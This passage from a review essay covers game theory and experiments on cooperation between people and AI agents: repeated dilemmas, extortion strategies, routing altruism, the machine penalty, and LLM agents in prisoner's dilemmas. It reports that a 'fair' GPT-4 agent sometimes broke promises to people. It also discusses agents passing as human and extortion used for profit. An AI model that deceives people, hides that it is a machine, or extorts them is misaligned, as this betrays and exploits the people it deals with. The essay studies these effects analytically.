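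The type of help also matters. Sescon argues that the dilemma arises when help substitutes for effort, and gives the hypothetical example of a farmer who works four hours a day. Giving the household more food than it needs to cover its shortfall might cut this to two hours, while equipment and training might raise it to eight if the farmer has enough land to use them. In data on Philippine households, Sescon found that gifts and remittances were generally associated with less work, but with more work among people who already worked a great deal.

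### Threats in repeated play

Withholding help can pay for itself if the same people meet again. Suppose an agent cooperates until its partner defects and then defects in every later round. After each round, there is a probability *δ* of another one. Using the labels from the first section (*T* for the lone defector's payoff, *R* for mutual cooperation and *P* for mutual defection), a partner who always cooperates expects to earn *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. A partner who defects from the start gets *T* once and *P* from then on, or *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when

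*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35

Anwar and Georgalos used a probability of 0.8. At that setting, a person who always cooperated with this agent would earn 150 on average, compared with 105 for always defecting, so a purely selfish person who understood the agent's rule would cooperate.

The punishment doesn't have to last forever. An agent could play tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 7 and loses 30 in the next round, if there is one. This leaves the partner worse off on average once the probability of another round exceeds 7/30, or about 0.23. Deterring a partner who defects permanently takes a higher probability, so the threshold stays at 0.35. Unlike permanent punishment, tit for tat lets a person who defects by mistake, or to test the agent, get back to cooperation.

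Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If the partner believes that the agent will defect anyway, the partner should defect too, so the agent has to make its rule known or demonstrate it. It also has to be willing to carry out its threat to defect in return. As the first section showed, a perfectly impartial agent that judges each round separately prefers cooperating with a defector (a score of 18.5) to defecting in return (17). Anyone who works this out can defect and get 37 in every round. This is the Samaritan's dilemma again, and the agent must again follow a rule instead of doing whatever seems kindest at the time.

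A single agent's threat to stop giving is much weaker in a group. In the four-player pot, each player gets 32 tokens when everyone gives, and a lone free rider gets 44. If the other three then stop giving, the free rider gets only 20, and a continuation probability of 0.5 is enough to deter free riding. If only the agent stops, the free rider still gets 36, more than the 32 from cooperating, so no continuation probability is high enough to deter free riding. The agent needs at least one other player to stop as well, and withdrawing its tokens also hurts the people who were cooperating.

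With two players, an agent that can bind itself can induce cooperation without repeated play. In *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan, 2019), a leader commits to a response before the follower moves. The leader answers defection with defection, and answers cooperation with cooperation at a set probability. The follower gets 17 by defecting and 30 times that probability by cooperating, so cooperation is worthwhile at any probability above 17/30, or about 57%. A leader that reciprocates 60% of the time averages 32.8, while the follower averages 18. If the leader always reciprocates, both get 30. An agent that gives the follower's payoff a weight above 0.19 prefers to reciprocate always, while a more selfish one prefers to reciprocate only as often as needed to keep the follower cooperating.

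Babajanyan and colleagues point out that an unfair arrangement can be more stable than a fair one. A leader that breaks its promise by defecting gains 7 if it had promised always to reciprocate, but only 4.2 if it had promised to reciprocate 60% of the time. A follower who can do little to punish broken promises might therefore accept the worse terms, because the leader is more likely to keep them.

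### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson found that a player can control the relationship between both players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. They called strategies that do this "zero-determinant", after a step in the proof. The player needs to remember only the last round, and cooperates with a probability that depends on which of the four possible outcomes occurred. Here is how often the agent cooperates next under two such strategies, using the same payoffs as before.

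| What happened in the last round | Extortionate agent | Generous agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 78% | 100% |
| **Only the agent cooperated** | 5% | 56% |
| **Only the person cooperated** | 90% | 67% |
| **Both defected** | 0% | 13% |

Mutual defection gives each player 17, and the extortionate agent's average gain above that is always twice the person's. If the person always defects, both get 17. If the person always cooperates, they average 24.2 and the agent averages 31.4. No strategy gets the person more than 24.2 on average, so a purely selfish person who understands the situation always cooperates. People who resent the terms may not, and experiments can test whether they do.

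The generous agent accepts a loss instead. Mutual cooperation pays each player 30, and the agent's average payoff always falls short of that by twice as much as the person's. If the person always defects, they get 21.6 and the agent gets 13.1, but if they always cooperate, both get 30. Both strategies therefore give a selfish person a reason to cooperate fully, and when the person does, the pair earns 60 a round with the generous strategy instead of 55.5. An agent that cares about people would choose the generous strategy, at the risk of doing badly against anyone who keeps defecting.

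A third kind fixes the other player's average score. It is useless for steering, because a person who will earn the same whatever they do has no selfish reason to cooperate.

Press and Dyson concluded that these strategies would always dominate an opponent that adapts to improve its own score. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) disputes this for evolving populations, where a successful strategy spreads and increasingly meets copies of itself. Two of the extortionate agents above earn only 17 each when they meet. When an extortionate agent meets a generous one, the extortioner earns 25.7 and the generous agent earns 21.3. A generous newcomer among extortioners therefore earns more than the 17 they earn from each other, and an extortioner among generous agents earns less than the 30 they earn from each other. *From extortion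 to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reaches the same conclusion for a much wider range of strategies. In all but the smallest populations, generous strategies resist replacement and can displace the uncooperative zero-determinant ones.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) shows that extortion has much better prospects when the two players come from separate populations than when they come from the same one, because extortioners then never have to face each other. Artificial agents that deal only with people are in that position, so extortion may do better among them too. If people could leave an extortionate agent for another, competition might still discourage extortion, but the game doesn't include that option.

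### Agents that share the road

Sometimes an agent can raise welfare without changing what anyone else does. The economist Arthur Pigou gave an example with two roads between the same places. The slow road always takes an hour, and the fast one takes an hour multiplied by the share of traffic using it. Selfish drivers all take the fast road because it is never slower, so the trip takes everyone an hour.

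Now suppose that an agent controls a share *b* of the cars and sends them down the slow road. The average time, in hours, is

*b* + (1 − *b*)²

If the agent sends a fifth of the cars down the slow road, the average trip takes 0.84 hours, or about 50 minutes. The selfish drivers take 48 minutes without changing route. The agent's own passengers still take an hour. They are no worse off than before, but each could save 12 minutes by switching to the fast road, so the improvement depends on them giving up that saving. The agent could let them take turns on the fast road, though passengers who can choose another car may not wait for their turn. The best possible average is 45 minutes, with half the cars on each road, so an agent that controls more than half of all cars should still send only half of all cars down the slow road.

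*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) proves a more general result for simple networks in which each driver picks one of several roads and delay increases linearly with traffic. The paper bounds the ratio of total travel time to the lowest possible total. This ratio is at most 4/3 if every driver is selfish, and at most (4 − 2*α*)/(3 − *α*) if a share *α* of drivers is completely altruistic. The second bound equals 1.2 when half the drivers are altruistic and 1 when all are.

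In more complicated networks, altruism can make congestion worse. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studies networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, with a mixture of altruistic and selfish traffic. He calculates how much worse congestion can get than if everyone were selfish. The possible harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it shrinks to nothing as that share approaches zero or one. It is also greater when delays rise more steeply as roads fill up. For any mixture, the harm that altruism can do exceeds the harm that selfishness can do when everyone is selfish. These are worst cases, so they don't imply that a typical city would suffer. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, give the conditions under which altruistic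 traffic is guaranteed to help.

One weakness of the altruistic cars in such models is that each takes the other drivers' routes as given. It accounts for the delay it causes but not for how selfish drivers will change their routes in response. A single agent that controlled all the altruistic cars and could predict that response could at least avoid doing harm, by routing them as selfish drivers would.

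### Whole populations

Over a longer period, an agent's conduct may change the mix of selfish and cooperative people in a population. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who send AI agents to play a single prisoner's dilemma for them. Each person chooses either an unconstrained AI or a "moral" one that can only cooperate. Pairs meet at random and see each other's choice of AI before they act. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit from mutual cooperation. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is.

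With the payoffs used so far and an extra benefit of 24, conditional cooperators will cooperate without moral AI only if they make up at least half the population. If they make up only 40%, everyone defects and gets 17. If moral AI is available, some conditional cooperators adopt it, because other conditional cooperators can see that it will cooperate and so cooperate too. In equilibrium, 31% of conditional cooperators adopt it, and the average material payoff across the population rises to 18.3.

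Selfish people get the highest average material payoff, 19.5, because they always choose the unconstrained AI and exploit everyone who uses the moral AI, which can't defect. Conditional cooperators who keep the unconstrained AI get 18.6. Those who adopt the moral AI get only 12, though the extra benefit makes this worthwhile to them. Ao and Wu then assume that types with higher material payoffs become more common. They call the technology "self-liquidating" because conditional cooperators decline until they make up 31.5% of the population, at which point nobody wants the moral AI and everyone defects. Without the moral AI, conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40%.

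Making the commitment harder to see limits the damage. If each person notices the other's AI only 90% of the time, the commitment attracts less cooperation in return, so adoption stops when conditional cooperators have fallen to 35%. A slightly unreliable constraint increases the damage. If the moral AI leaves its user free to defect 10% of the time, it stays attractive for longer, and conditional cooperators fall to about 30%.

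If people can refuse a partner, there is an equilibrium in which everyone, including the selfish, uses the moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Everyone then gets 30, and selfish people no longer have an advantage. But Ao and Wu show that the selfish still do better in other equilibria, so the right to refuse doesn't guarantee the good outcome. The decline happens only if preferences that bring material success spread, which could take generations if it happens at all. The decline also requires an AI that cooperates with everyone. Ao and Wu cite earlier work by Moshe Tennenholtz in which programs read each other before acting and can sustain cooperation in a single round by making it depend on what they read.

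*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023), by Zimmaro and colleagues, compares unconditional and conditional help. In their model, simulated people play single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in a population that also contains AI agents. "Samaritan" agents cooperate with everyone, while "discriminatory" agents help only cooperators. Samaritan agents produce more cooperation than discriminatory ones when people are slow to copy those who earn more, but the reverse is true when people copy them quickly.

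The payoffs explain the second half of this result. Against a Samaritan, a person gets 37 by defecting and 30 by cooperating, so unconditional help rewards defection. Against a discriminatory agent, cooperating gets 30 and defecting gets 17. If all the other people defect, a selfish person earns more overall by cooperating only when more than 57% of encounters are with discriminatory agents. That threshold falls to 35% if the others already cooperate, so it would take more agents to start cooperation than to keep it going. Samaritans may do better in slow-changing societies because people who pay little attention to earnings still copy the cooperation they see around them.

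A study in *npj Complexity* by Christoph Adami of Michigan State University and a colleague also favours reciprocity, in a public goods game. Its "human players" were almost certainly simulated, although the subtitle of the university's press release, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, refers to agents that "override natural human greed". Neither the release nor its web version, *Study asks: can AI make society less selfish?*, gives the number of participants or describes how they were recruited, and both describe players who "behave like separate populations". The study is better read as a population model than as evidence of how people react to AI.

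In a study of three kinds of agent, those that always cooperated did not get the players to cooperate. When players could control how much the agents cooperated, they left the giving to the agents and kept the benefits, which made matters worse. Agents that copied the players made cooperation easier to achieve.

The four-player pot shows why copying might work. A player who gives one token gets 0.4 back. Agents that always give add the same amount to that player's income whatever the player does, so giving still loses 0.6 per token. But if one agent matches the player's gifts, each token given brings back 0.8, and with two such agents it brings back 1.2, which makes giving profitable even for someone purely selfish. However, somebody has to supply the agents' tokens, and the effect is weaker if the agents copy the group's average, because one person's gift then changes their behaviour less.

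## Experiments in which one person plays with one machine

People often cooperate less when they know that their partner is a machine, a drop that researchers call the machine penalty. A strictly self-interested player would have no reason to treat the two differently if the machine made the same moves as a person. When an agent cooperates to encourage people to do the same, they may just benefit from its cooperation without returning it.

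### People trust the machine and exploit it anyway

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to be selfish. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested this by asking participants to predict their partner's choice as well as make their own. Each participant played one game once, with either a person or a program, for points worth two cents each. The experimenters told participants that the program was being developed to reason like a human, and it copied the pattern of human choices in each game.

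In the trust game, the first player can end the game at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. In the other three games, both players choose at the same time. The prisoner's dilemma works as before. In "chicken", a player also earns more by defecting than by cooperating if the partner cooperates, but mutual defection leaves both with nothing. In the "stag hunt", a player who expects the partner to cooperate earns most by cooperating too.

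| | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with a program | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected a program to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust, first player** | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| **Trust, second player** | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| **Chicken** | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| **Stag hunt** | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the program as from a person, so distrust doesn't explain these choices. The gap was largest among second players in the trust game, who already knew that their partner had trusted them. Among people who expected their partner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with a program.

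The stag hunt tests another possible motive for exploiting machines, the wish to beat them. A player who defects against a cooperative partner wins 50 points to 0, but would have earned 100 by cooperating. Few people defected, and the difference between human and machine partners was not statistically significant. So people seem to exploit machines for gain rather than to beat them. Participants also reported guilt after exploiting a person but not after exploiting a program.

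A strictly self-interested second player would always take the 100 points. A quarter of second players took them when their partner was a person, and about two thirds did when their partner was a program. An agent therefore can't count on the goodwill that people show each other.

The tendency to exploit machines more than people varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan, who cooperated with programs as much as with people and felt much the same about exploiting either. The researchers had predicted that Japanese participants would exploit machines too, though perhaps less than Americans. They reused their American figures from 2021, so the study doesn't retest the American result.

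People may exploit machines because nobody seems to lose when a machine loses. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had participants at the Universitat Jaume I in Spain play the prisoner's dilemma with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a human. In single games, participants cooperated with the agent as readily as with a human partner. In games repeated a limited number of times, they cooperated with it less than with a human and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate. Having a person behind the machine may have raised cooperation in single games, where Karpus and colleagues had found that people cooperated less with machines, but it didn't remove the difference in repeated games.

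People seem less willing to destroy a machine's earnings when another person could receive them, but no more generous to the machine. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), pairs took turns proposing how to divide 100 points. After one refusal, an agreed share was worth 60% of its face value to one player and 40% to the other. After two, it was worth 36% and 16%. Proposers offered more to a human than to an agent running on a GPT model, and they didn't offer the agent significantly more when its earnings could go to another participant. But people were more willing to accept unfair offers from the agent when its earnings could go to someone else.

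### Older machines, and the price of disclosure

The best-known early experiments used learning algorithms that couldn't hold a conversation. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 such algorithms and selected S++, which performed best overall. S++ has a set of ready-made strategies and looks for a different one when its earnings fall below an expected level that it updates as it plays. S++ and its human partners reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds across four repeated games. Pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently.

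The researchers then gave the algorithm a fixed list of messages that matched its current strategy, and let it respond to plans its partner proposed. In the last of their studies, 66 people played three games. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and the algorithm. The algorithm sent more threats and hostile remarks than people did, and less praise. But it usually carried out the plans it proposed and kept cooperating once cooperation was established, whereas many people broke their word or abandoned a working arrangement. Those who abandoned one nearly always earned less as a result.

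The earlier experiment's interface hid whether the partner was a person or a machine, so it couldn't measure whether people cooperate less when they know they are playing with a machine. In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues separated the effect of the partner from the effect of what participants were told about it, in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*. They recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, without messages, with either a person or the algorithm S++. About half the participants received a true description of their partner, and the rest received a false one.

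People cooperated in 46% of rounds with an algorithm and 41% with other people. Cooperation between people declined over time, but cooperation with the algorithm held steady because it rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished prolonged defection. People cooperated less with any partner they believed to be a machine. This belief lowered cooperation with the algorithm by about ten percentage points, enough to cancel its advantage over human partners. Labelling a partner a machine made no significant difference in the first round, but in the second and third it reduced cooperation even when partners had behaved the same way so far.

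The penalty also made the algorithm less likely to try for mutual cooperation, because its expected earnings fell as people defected. Those expectations fell further when its partners knew it was a machine. A learning agent can therefore respond to people's prejudice by cooperating less, which helps to confirm the prejudice.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried a remedy that needed no deception. They told another 190 people that the data suggested they would do better by treating the machine like a human. The advice was sound, since people who cooperated more tended to earn more, but it had almost no effect.

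S++ is a poor guide to what current systems can do, but disclosing that an agent is a machine is still a problem with newer ones. A team led by the economist Fabian Dvorak has tested how people react when a language model makes choices that affect other people's earnings, and PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that trust suffered when people knew about the AI. An agent could avoid this problem by passing as human, but it can't ask a particular partner's permission without revealing that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people would instead have to agree in advance on a general policy about when machines may hide what they are.

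### An agent that sometimes broke its promises

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the published results of the GPT-4 experiment from the first section. The researchers tested whether agents with selfish, cooperative or fair personas could remove the machine penalty even when people were told that their partner was a machine. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and everyone knew that each round brought a new partner. Each player sent two messages to their partner before choosing. Some participants played with people, and others with agents of a single persona. In one version, the researchers said whether partners were humans or "intelligent machines", and in another they said only that partners could be either.

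The cooperative agent aimed for the best joint result, while the fair one slightly favoured itself. All three agents had the same instructions for reasoning about the game and writing persuasive messages. None was told to cooperate, defect, or make or break promises.

Participants cooperated about as often with the fair agent, which sometimes defected, as they did with other people. With the cooperative agent, which nearly always cooperated, they cooperated less, by about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals vary). With the selfish agent, the shortfall was nearly a full standard deviation.

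All three agents often got people to agree to cooperate, the fair agent most often, so talk alone didn't produce the difference. Afterwards, participants broke promises to agents more often than promises to people, but they broke promises to the fair agent less often than to the other two. The cooperative agent always kept its promises, the fair one occasionally broke them, and the selfish one often did.

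This pattern fits the fair agent's aims. The calculation in the first section showed that an agent that weights the other player's payoff fairly highly, but less than its own, can find it best to cooperate only when it expects the other player to cooperate. Human annotators who read the fair agents' reasoning found that the agents broke agreements mainly to avoid risk or unequal outcomes. Participants still rated the fair agents as more trustworthy than human partners, who also broke promises.

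It would be easy to conclude that occasional betrayal makes people cooperate. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to individual results, and people's cooperation does rise at first as agents break more promises, then fall. The peak is at a little under one promise in five. But the curve combines all three personas. Agents that never broke promises were mostly cooperative ones, and agents that often did were mostly selfish ones, so the rise could reflect any other difference between the cooperative and fair personas. The experimenters assigned the personas at random but not the betrayals, and they describe their findings about causes as correlations. (Whether an agent may break promises strategically is an ethical question for a later section.)

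People's beliefs about each other may matter more. After the game, participants guessed how often others in their situation had cooperated and earned a bonus if they were correct. Those who had played with the fair agent guessed highest, higher even than those who had played with people. Those who had played with the cooperative agent were divided, some expecting others to reciprocate and some expecting them to take advantage. These beliefs predicted a participant's own cooperation better than any opinion about the partner did. In games with agents, the next best predictor was the partner's perceived intelligence, followed by perceived fairness, whereas in games between people, perceived trustworthiness mattered. However, participants answered after playing, so they may have been describing their own behavior.

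The main findings were the same when participants didn't know whether their partner was a machine, so knowing that the partner is a machine doesn't explain them. Part of what looks like a penalty on machines may be a reaction to how the cooperative agent behaves, and people might treat an equally obliging human the same way.

### One conversation with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 participants at two British universities each play seven repeated games, each with the same partner from round to round. Participants with an AI partner knew it was an AI, and the model had no memory of earlier games. One conversation before each game raised cooperation from 49% of rounds to 84%, while a conversation before every round raised it only to 85%. Participants who talked with another person before every round cooperated in 76% of rounds.

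The model's advantage over a human partner, 8.4 points before rounding, fell just short of conventional statistical significance and shrank to three points in the last three games. The safe conclusion is that people who could talk cooperated with the model at least about as much as with each other. The experiment can't show whether people cooperate less with the model than with a human when they can't talk, because no group played with a human partner in silence.

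GPT-5.2 began by cooperating in nearly every game and condition, while people who couldn't talk beforehand did so only 50% to 65% of the time. In the silent games, the person defected first in 99.6% of the cases where cooperation broke down. People learned as they played, and mutual cooperation rose from 34% of rounds in the first three silent games to 52% in the last three. Talking before the first move increased cooperation at least as much as this experience did.

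Anwar and Georgalos also estimated how many people followed each of six simple rules. The rule "always defect" fitted 40% of people who played in silence, but 2% of those who talked before each game. This is the best sign in these experiments that an agent can influence people who would otherwise look after themselves. Those who talked may have been just as selfish, though. The chance of another round was high enough for a selfish person to do better by cooperating with a partner who retaliates, and the conversation may have made that clear.

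GPT-5.2 stated a recognisable rule for the whole game, usually a version of tit for tat, in 98% of its conversations before a game, and it made a threat in 95%. People stated such a rule in 21% of theirs. Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out threats only half the time. Their appendix suggests that the finding on threats mostly describes the model. The finding rests on 108 cases that combine both speakers, but the model made about 544 of the 558 threats recorded in the chats before every round. If so, GPT-5.2 often failed to punish a defection after threatening to, and people kept cooperating anyway.

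The estimates also suggest that people who talked every round tended to reciprocate with a human partner but to cooperate unconditionally with the model. The evidence for this is weak, because reciprocators and unconditional cooperators behave the same way until someone defects, and fewer than one in six rounds in those games followed a defection.

A bigger worry is that the people who talked with the AI were all in Lancaster, while those who played in silence or with a human partner were in Birmingham. Both main comparisons therefore also compare two laboratories. The student populations are similar, and a difference in location is unlikely to account for 35 points, but it could account for eight. People also had 40 seconds to talk with a human before each round and 120 with the AI, to allow for the model's delays.

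### Why the results differ

Wang and colleagues found that people in China cooperated less with two of their three agents than with other people. Anwar and Georgalos found no such gap in Britain once participants could talk. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the British experiment used an agent similar to the one that avoided the penalty in China. That agent, GPT-5.2, was a conditional cooperator whose play is best described as tit for tat. The fair agent in China, which drew as much cooperation as people did, was also a conditional cooperator. The British experiment had no counterpart to the agent in China that failed because it was kind.

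Repeated play may explain part of any remaining difference, because people have more to lose by exploiting a partner they will meet again, but it can't be the whole explanation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found a penalty over 50 rounds, and Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found one in repeated games but not in single ones, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Defecting is safer near a known end than in a game that may always continue, which could account for part of their result. In the British experiment, half of the choices in silent games were defections despite the prospect of more rounds.

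The power to retaliate is a better candidate, provided that people know about it. A second player in the trust game can exploit a program without risking retaliation. S++ punished persistent defection but couldn't explain its rule, so people had to work it out as they played, whereas GPT-5.2 explained its rule before the first move. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect support from online games with no fixed end. They replaced human opponents with algorithms that either imitated people or maximised profit. The theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's choices better when they played the profit-maximisers, which suggests that people respond more closely to incentives when the machine does too.

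Retaliation explains less in the Chinese experiment, where nobody expected to meet the same partner again. A selfish person would do best by defecting in every round, so the fair agent's willingness to defect couldn't deter them. The agent must have influenced people in some other way, such as by giving them a sense that cooperation was normal or that their partner was hard to exploit.

GPT-5.2 is much more capable than GPT-4 and may have persuaded more people with better arguments. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because the three personas in Wang and colleagues' experiment produced very different results even though GPT-4 played all of them. The same researchers also simulated games with three other models, whose fair agents occasionally broke agreements too. No people took part, so the simulations can't show how people would have responded.

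The samples also differ, and the Japanese result shows that the penalty can vary by country. Nobody has run the same experiment with both Chinese and British students, so national differences could be confounding the comparison.

An older experiment counts against the idea that an agent has to break promises. *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022) matched people with partners that either kept or didn't keep a commitment to cooperate. Roughly 60% to 80% of participants cooperated with a partner that kept its commitment over repeated trials, whether human or AI.

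The evidence favours an agent that offers to cooperate, says how it will respond to defection, and is believed. A direct test would let GPT-5.2 talk with people as before but instruct it never to retaliate or make threats. If people still cooperated in 84% of rounds, agreement alone would be enough to sustain cooperation. A drop after a few games would show that cooperation had depended on the threat of retaliation.

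### When the machine demands more than its share

An agent can also hold firmly to a strategy that favours itself, like the extortionate strategies in the previous section, which take most of the gain from cooperation. With the numbers used there, a person who never cooperates loses 7.2 points a round compared with always cooperating, while the agent loses 14.4. Refusing to cooperate is therefore an effective punishment for anyone willing to accept the loss.

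Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with extortionate or generous strategies. The extortioners earned more than each of their human opponents but less than the generous strategies did, because people refused to cooperate fully with them even though refusing lowered their own earnings. With the numbers above, a little resistance is enough to make extortion worse for the agent than mutual cooperation, which would earn it 30 points a round. Extortion earns more only if the agent secures more than nine tenths of the 14.4 points that the person can withhold.

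People may resist extortion less when they know that the extortioner is a computer. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Zhijian Wang and colleagues found that extortion earned more than generosity when the games were long enough and participants knew they were playing a computer. People feel less guilt toward a machine, and they may also feel less anger when it treats them unfairly. If so, machines would be both easier to exploit and better at exploiting people. An agent designed to weigh people's welfare has little use for extortion, but a company that runs an agent for profit might use it.

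### What a game for two leaves out

These games can separate causes that are mixed together in everyday life. Karpus and colleagues ruled out distrust by asking for predictions, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used false labels to separate the effect of what a partner is from the effect of what it does. Players choose for real money, so the results don't depend on what people say they would do. But the sums are small, and a second player in the trust game gained just 60 cents by exploiting the program. With a month's wages at stake, people might feel less guilt about exploiting a human partner, or be more tempted to exploit either kind of partner.

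The experimenters also tell players exactly what each outcome pays. Drivers who meet at a narrow stretch of road have to guess what the other driver wants, and they may not notice they are in a dilemma. An agent outside the laboratory would have to explain the situation before it could propose a deal, and people would have reason to doubt its explanation because it has a stake in the outcome.

A high rate of cooperation doesn't always mean higher welfare. With the payoffs from the British experiment, someone who exploits an always-cooperative machine earns 37 points instead of 30. If nobody benefits from the machine's earnings, its partner gains and no one loses, so an agent designed only to benefit that partner should allow the exploitation. Exploitation does harm when somebody bears the machine's losses, such as its owner or the passengers in a self-driving car that nobody lets into traffic.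 The fair agent in China drew more cooperation, but it sometimes defected on people who had trusted it.

An agent with a single partner can direct its response at the person who defected. The previous section showed that this is harder in a group, so an agent that gets 84% cooperation from people one at a time could still fail with five of them together.

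## Experiments that place artificial agents inside human groups

An agent in a group can't easily punish one defector without hurting the others, so it may have more influence by changing who deals with whom than through its own play. Shirado and Christakis (2020) tested both kinds of influence with very simple programs in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*. The programs raised cooperation only when they helped people change partners.

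### Cutting ties to defectors

The researchers recruited 1,024 people online and put them in 64 groups of 16. Each person started with a dollar and links to about four others, called neighbours. In each of 30 rounds, a player could cooperate, which cost five cents per neighbour and gave every neighbour ten cents, or defect, which cost and gave nothing. Players had to make the same choice for all their neighbours, and they didn't know when the game would end. After each round, the software picked 5% of all pairs of people and let one member of each pair drop an existing link or create a missing one. That person could see what the other had just done and didn't need the other's consent.

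In groups without programs, 65.1% of people cooperated in the first round and 36.4% in the last. In most of the other groups, each person had an extra neighbour that was a program, but the players didn't know this. Neither programs that always cooperated nor programs that played tit for tat stopped the decline. This may be because a person with five or six neighbours saves at least 25 cents by defecting for a round, while a single tit-for-tat neighbour can punish this only by withholding ten cents in the next round. A program that always cooperates doesn't punish defection at all.

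Other programs also cooperated every time, but after each round they offered the person they were linked to an extra choice about a link with another group member. People could ignore the offer. The table gives the average share of people who cooperated, across eight groups of each kind.

| What the programs offered | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| **No programs** | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| **A link picked at random, to make or break** | 67.2% | 68.1% |
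| **A new link to a cooperator** | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| **A chance to cut a link to a defector** | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Introducing people to cooperators helped defectors most. For example, a cooperator with five neighbours, three of whom cooperate, receives 30 cents a round and pays 25. If this person drops one defector, they save five cents a round and the defector loses ten. If a program instead introduces a new defector to this person, the defector gains ten cents a round, while the cooperator, who cannot refuse, pays five more and gets nothing back. People's choices were consistent with these payoffs. They were less likely to cooperate the more neighbours they had, and more likely the more of those neighbours cooperated. Gaining or losing a defector therefore changed their behaviour much more than gaining or losing a cooperator did.

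The offers to cut ties also gave selfish people a reason to cooperate. Suppose a group's only defector has six neighbours. Defecting earns the defector 60 cents instead of 30, but the programs then give all six neighbours a chance to cut ties. If they all do, the defector earns nothing in the next round. In groups where the programs made these offers, cooperators formed clusters and gradually came to earn more than defectors, which did not happen under any other strategy.

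Some of the benefit came from more chances to change partners. All three kinds of offer raised the share of pairs who could change their link in a given round from 5% to 16%, and random offers were enough to keep cooperation steady. Choosing which links to offer, rather than offering them at random, added about 11 percentage points to cooperation by the last round. The groups that received offers to cut ties happened to start with the lowest cooperation, so part of their 19-point rise may be a return to the usual level. They still ended well above 68.2%, the average starting rate across all groups in the six main conditions.

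However, cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector loses five cents a round, because the defector gains ten cents from the link and the cooperator pays five. The loss lasts until somebody starts to cooperate or finds a new partner. The number of links fell at first, but by the last round it had recovered to the level of groups without programs. An agent that used this method would cause an early loss, borne mostly by defectors, in exchange for a later gain.

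Shirado and Christakis placed a single program with five links in each of eight more groups. It dropped neighbours who defected and linked itself to cooperators. If a cooperating neighbour had a link to a defector, the program offered to cut it. If all of that neighbour's neighbours cooperated, the program offered an introduction to another cooperator. Cooperation was significantly higher than in groups with no program. Eventually more than half of the program's offers were introductions. These had done much damage when programs offered them to everyone from the start, but they were safe here because the program offered them only to cooperators surrounded by cooperators. Shirado and Christakis didn't test groups with one program that made random offers, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from these rules.

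They also ran groups in which players knew which neighbours were programs and which offers came from them, and the offers to cut ties still worked. People often cooperate less with a machine, as the previous section showed, but these players didn't have to feel any obligation to the program, because dropping a defector was already in their interest. The researchers tested visibility only with the programs that offered to cut ties, so the other kinds might fare differently if people could identify them.

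### Generosity toward the other side

An agent may sometimes need to build links between people instead of cutting them, for example between two groups whose members favour their own. *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism* (Igwe and Durrheim, 2024) tested whether generous programs could set an example. In the first study, 280 students played in games of eight, split into two teams of four. The split was random, but players believed that their teammates had made similar guesses about the number of dots in a picture. In each of 30 rounds, every player gave one token to a player of their choice. Between one and four of the eight players were programs that gave only to the other team, but the students thought that everyone was human.

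The team that received the tokens gave more in return. The programs' own teammates did not copy them, but gave the programs less than they gave human teammates and rated them as less fair (3.10 out of 5, against 3.48). The students didn't know they were dealing with machines, so they were reacting to what looked like disloyalty. Igwe and Durrheim conclude that the programs reinforced favouritism among their teammates. But the first study included no games without programs, so it can't show whether the programs increased favouritism.

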